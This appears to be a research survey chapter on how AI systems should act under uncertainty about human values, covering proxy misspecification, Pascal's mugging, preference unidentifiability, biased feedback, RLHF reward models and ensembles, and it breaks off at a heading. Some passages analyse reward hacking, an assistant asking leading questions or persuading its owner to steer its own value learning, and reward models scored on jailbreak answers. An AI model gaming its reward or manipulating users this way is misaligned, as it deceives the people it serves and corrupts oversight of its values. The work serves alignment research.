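Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers find the first two easiest to measure, so they tell the system to maximise those. Suppose the attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16. As the system works, the total could rise as high as 20, with every attribute at 5. But because the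 system is maximising only revenue and quality, it continues until those are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0, for a total of 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the total eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers chose.

In general, they prove that optimising any such proxy eventually pushes true utility below any level one cares to name, under two conditions:

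- For every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example, diversity and well-being stop at 0, which limits the damage.

The first condition holds, for example, when each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, and each further gain in an attribute adds less utility per unit of resources. It fails if the person values the sum of two attributes and that sum can be at most 10. A robot that raises one attribute by lowering the other then leaves the total at 10, so the omission does no harm.

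Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two repairs. The first is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but the robot has to hold constant many things that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep revising the proxy. If the robot wastes no resources, a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most to her per unit of resource is sure to help, as long as the changes are small. If the robot might waste resources, the only plan that guarantees no loss is to switch it off at once.

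Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) later found a danger even when rewards are limited. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they assume that every outcome is worth between −1 and 1 to the designer, and they compare two AIs that know nothing about what she wants. One also knows nothing about the world and does little good or harm, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays down. The other is highly capable and pursues an arbitrary goal, so it may turn the world into something nobody wants. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values of these two AIs' results.

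They then ask how much a fixed proxy must reveal about the designer's reward function to keep a capable AI above the threshold. The lower bound, in bits, is

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{v} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right]$$

where V is the threshold, v is slightly more than the arbitrary goal would earn on average, and p is the largest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the AI could bring about any particular outcome. The proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about the next. It also assumes that which results are attainable is independent of which are desirable.

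If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is small for a modern training set. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher, because fully describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them. Their conclusion therefore depends on how rare good outcomes are and how well an AI can generalise between them. They extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share one reward and argue that grouping helps little, but they still treat the groups as independent.

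The bound also covers a proxy that is the posterior mean of the reward function, given what the designer has told the AI. That proxy stays fixed while the AI learns about the world, so the failure comes from not updating the posterior rather than from the expected-loss rule. In the model, uninformed behaviour can turn out much better than pursuing an arbitrary goal, so the effects of ordinary actions are evidence about what is good. An AI with a correct prior that updated on this evidence would do at least as well on average as the best uninformed policy, because it could still choose that policy. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI keep learning what the designer wants as it acts. They also prove that an AI can improve on the uninformed baseline using a proxy with very little information, if it stays close enough to that baseline.

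### A tiny chance of enormous stakes

Under the expected-loss rule, a large enough utility can outweigh any small probability. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of one in a billion to a strange hypothesis under which deleting the files has a utility of minus a trillion. That lowers the expected utility of deletion by 1,000. Another hypothesis, equally improbable, gives archiving a utility of minus ten trillion, which lowers its expected utility by 10,000. The owner's feelings about the files can change the expected utility of deletion by at most 50, so even telling the assistant exactly what she wants would not change its choice between deleting and archiving.

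This problem is usually called Pascal's mugging. It is worse when hypotheses about human values have no common unit, because the enormous stakes may come only from the scale chosen for one hypothesis's utilities. If utilities are unbounded, an action may also have no expected utility to maximise. For example, if hypothesis n (n = 1, 2, 3, …) has probability 1/2ⁿ and gives an action the utility (−2)ⁿ, it contributes (−1)ⁿ to the sum, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0 and never converges.

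One reply is to bound the utilities. If they all lie between −100 and 100, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion can shift the comparison between two actions by at most 0.0000002. The average then always exists, and the assistant focuses on the owner again.

But a bound on utility can misrepresent her preferences. Suppose losing one treasured folder has a utility of −90, and losing everything she has ever saved has a utility of −100, the lowest value the scale allows. The assistant would then be indifferent between certainly losing the folder and a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. If she would much rather lose the folder, the bound is wrong. A bound also doesn't prevent other failures, such as those in Marklund and colleagues' model, where rewards are already bounded.

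Another reply is to ignore any hypothesis whose probability is below a cut-off, such as one in a thousand. The result then depends on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. If she splits the keepsake hypothesis, which has a probability of 10 per cent, into 200 equally likely kinds of keepsake, each kind has a probability of one in two thousand. Each falls below the cut-off, so the assistant ignores them all and deletes the files.

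Small risks also add up. If each of 5,000 folders independently has a one in two thousand chance of containing keepsakes, an assistant that ignores this chance will clear them all, with about a 92 per cent chance of destroying something treasured. It would account for this combined risk if it applied the cut-off to its plan for the whole disk. If it ignored a fixed worst fraction of each action's results, instead of individual hypotheses, its choices would no longer depend on how the designer divides the hypotheses. But it would then ignore how bad those results are, which is the weakness of value at risk.

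Of the failures here, this one gives the best reason to blame the rule itself. If the probabilities and utilities are right, the rule recommends letting far-fetched hypotheses determine the choice, and many people would refuse. Someone who refuses has to accept either a limit on how much anything can matter or a rule that sometimes ignores real risks. In practice, though, the posterior is the first thing to doubt. Nobody can check whether a probability of one in a billion should have been one in a trillion, and an AI that searches many actions for the highest expected utility will tend to find the ones whose expected utility such errors inflate most.

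### Values that choices cannot reveal

The assistant learned about its owner from two dismissed reminders by assuming that she usually does what suits her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an AI can learn without such an assumption. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which turns her wants into actions and includes her biases and mistakes. Any reward function can produce any behaviour, given the right planner, so even an AI that could predict everything she does would not know what she wants.

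This limits how much the assistant can learn from dismissed reminders. Suppose it assigns probability s to the owner systematically picking the worse option, so that her rationality coefficient β is −1 instead of 1. An owner who treasures her files but chooses perversely dismisses a reminder with probability 0.75, and so does an owner who thinks they are junk and chooses sensibly. Dismissals therefore can't change the odds between these two explanations. If junk and keepsakes start out equally likely, the probability of junk approaches 1 − s as dismissals accumulate, but never exceeds it. The assistant deletes the files only if that probability is above 0.88. If s is 0.15, it will archive them however many reminders she dismisses, but if s is 0.05, it will delete them after enough dismissals.

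It is tempting to dismiss the perverse owner as a contrived explanation and give more weight to simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They find three accounts that are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and does it.
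- She wants the opposite of what she does at each moment, and always picks the worst option.

A realistic account of her aims and biases should need a longer program. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also leaves the behaviour the same and adds very little length, so the opposite of her true reward function is about as simple as the true one. These results are partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

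The potential harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, if any reward function is possible, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Asking the person does not avoid the problem, because her answers are also behaviour that the AI has to explain with a planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must supply *normative assumptions* about how people's choices relate to their wants, because observation alone can't establish them. They do not think this is hopeless, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational and so must already share such assumptions. But more data can't correct the prior on this point, so a figure such as 0.85 for junk may mostly reflect what the designer assumed about human reason, even though the posterior follows correctly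 from the prior and neither the loss function nor the rule is at fault.

### Evidence that stays biased

Even if an AI has a sensible model of how people choose, it matters whose choices it observes. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) list well-known survey errors that, unlike random sampling error, do not shrink as a data set grows. Some people are missing from the list that researchers sample from, some refuse to take part, and others skip sensitive questions. Those who answer may agree with whatever the question suggests, or pick the first or last option.

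Suppose a company surveys its users to set the assistant's prior probability that an old folder contains keepsakes. The true proportion is 20 per cent, but owners of keepsakes are half as likely to answer the survey, so the survey estimate is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 per cent. That is below the 12 per cent at which deletion stops being best, so the assistant deletes folders that it should archive. Surveying ten million users would leave this bias in place and make the estimate look more certain.

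Rodemann and colleagues prefer to base an AI's values on explicit principles. One is that preferences should be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. People generally accept this principle but often break it in experiments, especially when there are many options, which Rodemann and colleagues attribute to oversight. They describe a method in which a person makes only some of the comparisons and the rest are inferred by transitivity. Relying on transitivity this way is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It helps if the inconsistencies are slips, but if they come from a conflict between two things the person values, the method hides the conflict.

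For evidence, they compared two ways of choosing words from the same language model. One, DoubleExp, produced text statistically closer to human writing in all three collections they tested. The other, contrastive search, scored higher on a fixed formula that rewards coherence and variety. Human judges preferred contrastive search, by 57 to 73 per cent for coherence and about 61 per cent for fluency. So imitating what people write was a poor guide to what they like to read. But the judges' opinions are also observations of people, so the comparison supports choosing a better measure more than relying on principles alone.

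Rodemann and colleagues object mainly to learning values from behaviour before an AI is deployed, because biases in the data are then hard to separate from everything else it has learned. They accept using observation to correct a system after deployment. They also acknowledge that training on human feedback has let smaller language models perform well at lower cost. An AI that follows the expected-loss rule has to learn its user's preferences somehow, so they are best read as asking designers to include the sampling and response biases in the likelihood. A designer who knew that owners of keepsakes answer half as often could recover the correct 20 per cent.

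### Evidence that the AI can influence

The assistant can also influence the evidence it receives. Suppose it may ask its owner either "What should I do with these files?" or "Shall I clear out this clutter?" Owners answer the neutral question truthfully. Everyone who regards the files as junk says "yes" to the leading question, but so do half of those who treasure them. If the assistant treats the owner's answer as the definition of what she wants, it expects a utility of 9.6 from the neutral question, as before, and 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8 from the leading one. It therefore asks the leading question, but its true expected utility is only 7.3 because it destroys keepsakes in 5 per cent of cases.

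*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives two conditions meant to prevent an AI from steering what it learns about its reward function. A learning process is *unriggable* if the AI can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the AI is learning about a fact that its actions don't affect. If a process is riggable, the AI may accept a result that is certainly worse under every possible reward function in order to push the learning in a convenient direction.

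An unriggable learning process can still give the wrong answer. Suppose junk and keepsakes are equally likely, and the assistant swaps the labels on the two buttons the owner uses to answer. The probability it then assigns to junk still averages 0.5, so it has not rigged the result, but it learns the wrong answer every time.

Ordinary Bayesian learning about a fixed fact satisfies both conditions. If y is the owner's answer and q is the question the assistant asks, then

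$$\sum_y p(y \mid q)\,p(\theta \mid y, q) = p(\theta)$$

However the question is worded, the assistant's expected posterior equals its prior, so it can't expect the answer to shift its belief in a convenient direction. It will prefer the neutral question because the answer is more informative. An assistant that wrongly thinks wording has no effect also has no reason to choose the leading question, though it will misread the answer if it happens to ask that question. Deliberate steering requires an update that departs from Bayes' rule, or a model in which the owner's wishes depend on what the assistant does. In the first case, the posterior is at fault. This fault can be hard to avoid because the designer has to specify in advance how evidence relates to values. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* notes that even asking a parent requires a definition of "asking" and of "parent".

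Sometimes the owner's wishes depend on what the assistant does. Suppose it could send her daily messages praising empty disks, which would leave only a 1 per cent chance that she still treasured the files. It would then ask her what to do with them and follow her answer.

| Plan | Expected utility by her present values | Expected utility by her later values |
|---|---|---|
| Ask now | 9.6 | 9.6 |
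| Persuade, then ask | 5.46 | 9.96 |

The campaign is a good idea by her later values but a bad one by her present values, even though the probabilities are the same in both columns. Evidence about her cannot settle which of her values the loss function should use. Always using her present values would stop the assistant from manipulating her, but it would also commit it to following wishes she may outgrow for good reasons of her own.

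Rodemann and colleagues use the term *reflexivity* for the general problem that people react to the conclusions others draw from observing them. A language model's answer may anchor a person's later judgements of what a good answer is, but standard training on human feedback assumes that her preferences stay the same. Rodemann and colleagues cite Carroll and colleagues (2024), who model preferences that change as people use AI systems, and Mitelut and colleagues (2023), who argue that AI should not aim at human intentions at all because it can reshape them.

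### Correct values and untrusted beliefs

Finally, an AI could know someone's values exactly and still do something she would object to, because it disagrees with her about the facts. Abram Demski makes this argument in *Policy Alignment*, a forum post from 2018. He compares two rules for an AI that knows a person's utility function U:

$$a_{\text{value}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[U \mid a], \qquad a_{\text{policy}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\text{person}}[U \mid a]$$

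The first rule uses the AI's beliefs about what its actions will do, while the second, which Demski calls policy alignment, uses the person's beliefs. In his example, an AI has a plan that it thinks will have many good consequences but that people think will have many bad ones, and there is no time to find out who is right. The AI would carry out the plan under the first rule but not under the second.

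Suppose the assistant knows that its owner treasures her files. Deleting them is worth 10 if a backup survives, because it frees space, and −50 if none does. Archiving them is worth 4. The assistant thinks the probability of a surviving backup is 0.95, which gives deletion an expected utility of 7. The owner thinks it is 0.2, which gives deletion an expected utility of −38. They agree on the value of each outcome, but the assistant prefers to delete the files and the owner prefers to archive them because they disagree about whether a backup survives.

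One commenter replied that an AI which knew the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its user would disapprove because she didn't know that it knew them. Another said that the point of a more intelligent assistant is to achieve things its user wouldn't have thought of. Demski answered that the second rule allows for this, because if a person trusts the AI's judgement on some question, then by her own beliefs the best policy is to let it act on that judgement. In the files example, deleting is better than archiving when the probability of a backup is above 0.9. When the assistant reports a probability of 0.95, the owner will want it to delete the files if she believes that backups exist in more than 90 per cent of such cases, but not if she thinks the true figure is nearer 70 per cent. It would be strange to design an assistant that ignored her doubts about its reliability.

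Demski also argues that we can't fully separate a person's beliefs from her values by observing her choices. An owner who never makes a backup may think her disk is unlikely to fail, or may care little if it does. Both descriptions can fit every choice she makes, so he sees no reason to keep her utilities and throw away her probabilities. A commenter objected that the two do differ, because new evidence changes probabilities but not an ideal utility function.

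The second rule also has problems. People's beliefs are often incoherent, so the AI has to decide which ones to take seriously, and it has to use its own beliefs to infer theirs. It may also explain a plan so persuasively that people come to approve of it, which makes their approval another kind of evidence that the AI can influence.

If the assistant is wrong about the backup, the error is in its posterior, as in most of the cases above. If it is right, deletion serves the owner well by her own values, but she had no way of knowing that it would. The expected-loss rule doesn't specify whose probabilities to use. As a compromise, one commenter proposed that the AI use its own beliefs but ask for clarification when its choice departs too far from what the person would approve of. That would work for the backup if the owner were awake, but not for Demski's own example, in which there is no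 time to ask.

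## How do language models trained on human preferences handle this uncertainty?

The assistant in the files example keeps a probability for each value hypothesis and weighs them all when it acts. Developers usually train chatbots on people's preferences using a single score for each answer, with no estimate of how uncertain that score is.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

The online RLHF Book describes the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in the form that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022:

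1. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it on questions followed by good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of rambling on from it.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use their choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a single number.
3. The chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

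RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, but still use comparisons for style and for preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

The reward model usually relies on the exponential model of choice, called the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options. With the rationality coefficient β set to 1, each extra point in an answer's score multiplies the odds that people prefer it by e, or about 2.7. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is maximum likelihood estimation, the method Milli and colleagues gave their robot.

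In the third step, developers also penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting point. For a prompt x, they look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y, π_ref is the model before this step, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) e^{r(x,y)/η}. If η is 0.5, an extra point of reward multiplies the odds of an answer by e², or about 7.4. The penalty is there because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from.

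### What a single score leaves out

Suppose answer A won 3 of its 4 comparisons with some standard answer, and answer B won 300 of 400. Maximum likelihood gives both the same score, ln 3 (about 1.1) above the standard answer's. But with a uniform prior on each answer's win rate, the posterior standard deviation of that rate is 0.18 for A and only 0.02 for B. Without some form of regularization, an answer that won its only two comparisons would get an infinite score.

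Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, object to the usual method on these grounds. They instead treat each comparison as a vote and estimate a distribution for the probability that an example beats an average one. This distribution is wide after a few votes and narrow after many. They use these estimates to learn a distribution of rewards, then train a policy to maximize its CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes. They report better worst-case performance than other methods in mazes and robot control, and also applied the method to a language model.

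By the averaging theorem, a developer could keep only the posterior mean of the reward and lose nothing, as long as the chatbot could learn no more about the user. The KL penalty doesn't change this, because it doesn't depend on the reward. But the fitted score is not a posterior mean, because it isn't pulled towards a prior when there are few comparisons. Training then searches an enormous number of possible answers for the highest scores, so it tends to pick answers whose scores are too high, which is the optimiser's curse. The chatbot ends up earning high scores with answers that people don't like, such as repetitive or very long ones. This is usually called *reward hacking*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes it as decision-making under a misspecified model.

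A single score also makes asking the user a question look worthless, as it did for Benavoli and colleagues' MAP robot. Earlier research on inverse reinforcement learning produced posteriors over rewards, but Lambert observes in *The Nature of Preferences* that the RLHF literature rarely mentions that field. He attributes this mainly to RLHF having developed through engineering.

### Doubt about one person and disagreement among many

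A probability of 0.15 that the files are keepsakes could come from thin evidence about this particular owner, or from excellent evidence that 15 per cent of all owners treasure their old files, with nothing to show which kind of owner she is. For a single decision about her files, the expected-loss rule gives the same result in both cases. But the cases differ in what further evidence would help. In the second case, an honest answer from her would resolve the uncertainty, even though millions more comparisons from the public would not change the estimate.

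A reward model that has no information about who is asking must give the same answer the same score for every user. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that developers who fit one reward model to a varied population are in effect building a "mythical" user, whose utilities best explain everyone's choices together. A language model that serves this user well may not serve real users well, even on average.

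### Pooled comparisons as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which answers the mythical user prefers. *Hidden context* is their term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the identity of the person choosing, their mood, or the instructions they were following.

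They prove that a reward model fitted to such choices ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule. With n possible answers, the Borda count of answer a is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

where an answer ties with itself and so scores one half. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

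For example, suppose a chatbot advises people on what to do with old files. The files are junk for 85 per cent of users and keepsakes for the other 15 per cent, and the utilities are the same as in the files example. Users always pick the advice they prefer.

| Advice | Utility if junk (85% of users) | Utility if keepsakes (15%) | Average utility | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
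| Delete | 10 | −40 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 1.25 |
| Archive | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Leave | 0 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.27 | −1.25 |

The reward model gives deletion a higher reward than archiving, although archiving has the highest average utility. A comparison shows which option someone prefers but not by how much, so the fitted rewards would be the same even if deletion had a utility of −4,000 for the people with keepsakes.

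Borda count can rank options differently from average utility even when, in every pair, most people prefer the option with the higher average. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs, option A is worth 10 to 60 per cent of people and 0 to the rest, option B is worth 3 to 90 per cent and 1 to the rest, and option C is worth 2 to everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, but the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33. B comes first on Borda count because it beats C by 90 to 10, while A beats B and C by only 60 to 40 each.

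The winner also depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose the developers add five slightly worse ways of archiving, such as one that loses the files' dates. Everybody prefers proper archiving to these, while the people with keepsakes prefer all five to deletion. Archiving now has a Borda count of 0.813 and deletion 0.806, so the chatbot switches to recommending archiving even though nobody's opinion has changed.

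People may even gain by misreporting what they want, a known weakness of the Borda count. If 40 per cent of users had keepsakes and everyone answered honestly, deletion would win with a score of 0.57 against 0.50 for archiving. If the users with keepsakes claimed to prefer archiving to leaving the files alone, archiving would rise to 0.63 and win, which they would prefer to deletion.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks answers in the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each answer, apart from some unusual distributions. Random slips of judgement might meet these conditions, but the files example does not, because people disagree far more about deletion than about archiving.

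A better fitting method can't remove the problem in general. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. The second is better on average. If it were worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the other half instead, it would be worse on average, but people would still split evenly between the two answers. A method that uses only these choices can't distinguish the two cases.

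Average utility may not be the right target. Averaging across people requires a common unit, as averaging across hypotheses does, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. The Borda count at least gives each person's choice the same weight. Developers who want equal weighting should choose the Borda count deliberately, because the fitted scores can be mistaken for average utilities.

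Real choices are noisy, and under the exponential model the noise carries some information about strength of feeling. Gölz and colleagues calculated how much this helps. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows the exponential model with rationality coefficient β. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. When each user supplies one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

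$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. For RLHF without a KL limit, they proved that the worst case grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) has since brought the upper bound down to twice the expression above, or about 5.1 in this example. With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β.

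An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, stays close to the best possible figure in both settings. It looks for a policy whose answers would not lose, on average, to those of any other permitted policy, instead of relying on a single reward function. These guarantees are for the worst possible population, and actual users may be much easier to satisfy.

### A reward model that records disagreement

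Siththaranjan and colleagues also built a reward model that outputs a distribution of utilities for each answer. In one version, the network gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other, it gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced utilities. The spread is meant to capture disagreement, so it does not vanish as the data grow.

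Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. In one part, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other, the less harmful one. The prompts revealed which goal applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite goal. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same goal as the people, it agreed with them 63 per cent of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned reward models from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and gave them pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into doing harm. In the cautious versions, an answer's score is the first percentile of its distribution, a form of value at risk.

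| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten utilities, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
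| Ten utilities, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the ten-utility version, caution more than halved the rate of harmful choices without making the model worse at judging helpfulness. A harmful answer that follows the user's instructions scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its utility distribution is wide and its first percentile is low. The distributions also showed that the data mixed two goals, although the networks had not been given that information. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77 per cent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent in the combined data.

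These figures describe which of two existing answers a reward model scores higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the cautious scores, and a chatbot trained that way might find harmful answers for which the reward model's predicted distribution of scores is too narrow.

Cautious scoring can also work against a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth −1 to the 80 per cent who don't need it and 20 to the others, while leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Mentioning it is better on average, by 3.2 to 0, but its first percentile is −1, so leaving it out gets the higher cautious score. If leaving it out is instead worth −20 to the poorer students and mentioning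 it is worth 0 to them, mentioning it gets the higher cautious score. Every student has the same preferences in both versions, so comparisons between the two answers can't show which version is right. As with the worst-case rule, the result depends on where zero is set, here for each group of students.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Recent experiments deal mostly with the other kind of uncertainty, where the reward model has too little evidence about an answer. This is convenient to study in *best-of-N* selection, where a chatbot writes N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. As N grows, the candidates include better answers, but also more odd ones that the reward model overrates.

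Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the score of any answer that looks unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using ordinary answers that the chatbot wrote to practice questions. The prediction is good on typical answers and poor on strange ones. If T(x, y) is the list of features for answer y to prompt x, and P(x, y) is the prediction, they select the answer with the highest value of

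$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ is the strength of the penalty.

They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and counted how often the selected answer was correct. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains reasoning problems from other fields. The table shows accuracy when the chatbot wrote 512 answers to each problem.

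| Problems | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3 per cent, then fell by almost 8 points as the number of answers grew. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6 per cent and fell by 1.5 points. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy with the penalty kept improving as the number of answers grew, which doesn't quite fit their figures. Results on GSM8K were best when the penalty had a weight of 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 ignores the reward.

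On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. A reward model can evidently be so misleading on unfamiliar problems that developers would do better to ignore its score than to subtract a penalty from it.

In one example, a long, wrong answer to a problem about laundry ranked first out of 1,000 on reward, while a short, correct answer to another problem ranked 976th. With the penalty, the wrong answer fell to 996th and the correct one rose to first. The wrong answer had also ignored the required format, so part of the gain may come from the penalty favoring answers laid out in the usual way. The networks that predicted the features most accurately were among the worst at selecting answers, apparently because they could predict the features of strange answers too.

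The penalty measures how unusual an answer is, which is only a proxy for uncertainty about its value. An unusual answer may be the right one for a user with unusual needs. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety and alignment, but they tested it on questions with correct answers, and there is often no correct answer to what someone wants.

### Committees of reward models

A more direct way to measure doubt is to train several reward models on the same task and see where their scores differ. Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the scores of such an *ensemble*: taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three approximate one formula,

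$$\tilde r = -\eta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\eta}\big]$$

where the average runs over the members' scores. They derive it by imagining an adversary who may shift probability towards low rewards but pays a price, set by η, for every departure from the ensemble's own distribution. When η is very large, the adversary can't afford to move and the result is the mean. As η approaches zero, the result falls to the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2η), which is the variance rule.

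Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| η | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

When η is 0.25, the variance rule gives a score far below −2, the lowest score from any member, because the members' scores form two opposed groups rather than a normal distribution. The rule is not cautious enough when η is 1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as a default because ensembles usually have between three and ten members, too few to estimate anything subtler than the variance well. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71 per cent with five members.

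The paper suggests giving η the value it already has in the KL penalty, which would leave developers one fewer number to tune. But it notes that the two uses are distinct and need not share a value, since one concerns how far a chatbot should stray from its starting point and the other how badly wrong its reward model might be. The paper is theoretical and does not test the suggestion. The expected-loss rule recommends the mean, so any further deduction needs one of the justifications for caution given earlier, most plausibly that the ensemble's distribution can't be trusted.

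An ensemble reveals only the errors that its members do not share. If all ten overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores agree, the variance is zero, and even the lowest score is too high. Between these extremes, suppose each member's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation ρ. The error of the mean of K members then has variance

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

If the correlation ρ between members' errors is 0.5, averaging ten members reduces the variance from 1 to 0.55, and no number of members can reduce it below 0.5. Members that learn from the same comparisons are likely to make correlated errors, and in some ensembles the members share all but the last part of a network to save compute. Hahami and colleagues cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced reward hacking, but their members had some failures in common. In those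 experiments, taking the lowest score could do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

A *Bayesian reward model* can estimate uncertainty with one network. In the version that Hahami and colleagues favour, the network turns an answer into a list of features h, and the reward is a weighted sum w·h. The developer uses a normal posterior for the weights, with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, instead of fixed values. The reward then has mean m·h and variance hᵀΣh, which is large for combinations of features that were rare in the preference comparisons. Brown and Niekum did something similar for Atari games. The method takes little compute, but it can't account for features that the network lacks, such as whether a reply is flattering or honest.

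Either kind of variance is useful only if it is large where the errors are large. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary comparison data make this harder, because they look the same whether a rater is 51 or 99 per cent sure. They propose collecting raters' degrees of confidence and training with a score that rewards accurate probabilities.

Caution at one stage of training can also backfire at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that keeping a model closer to its starting point while it learned from a fixed set of data made reward hacking worse when training continued on the model's own new answers. This contradicts the common assumption that such caution makes the later stage safer. The judge was an ensemble of three small reward models, and the failure arose when the later training produced answers unlike those the reward models were trained on.

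### Whether chatbots ask

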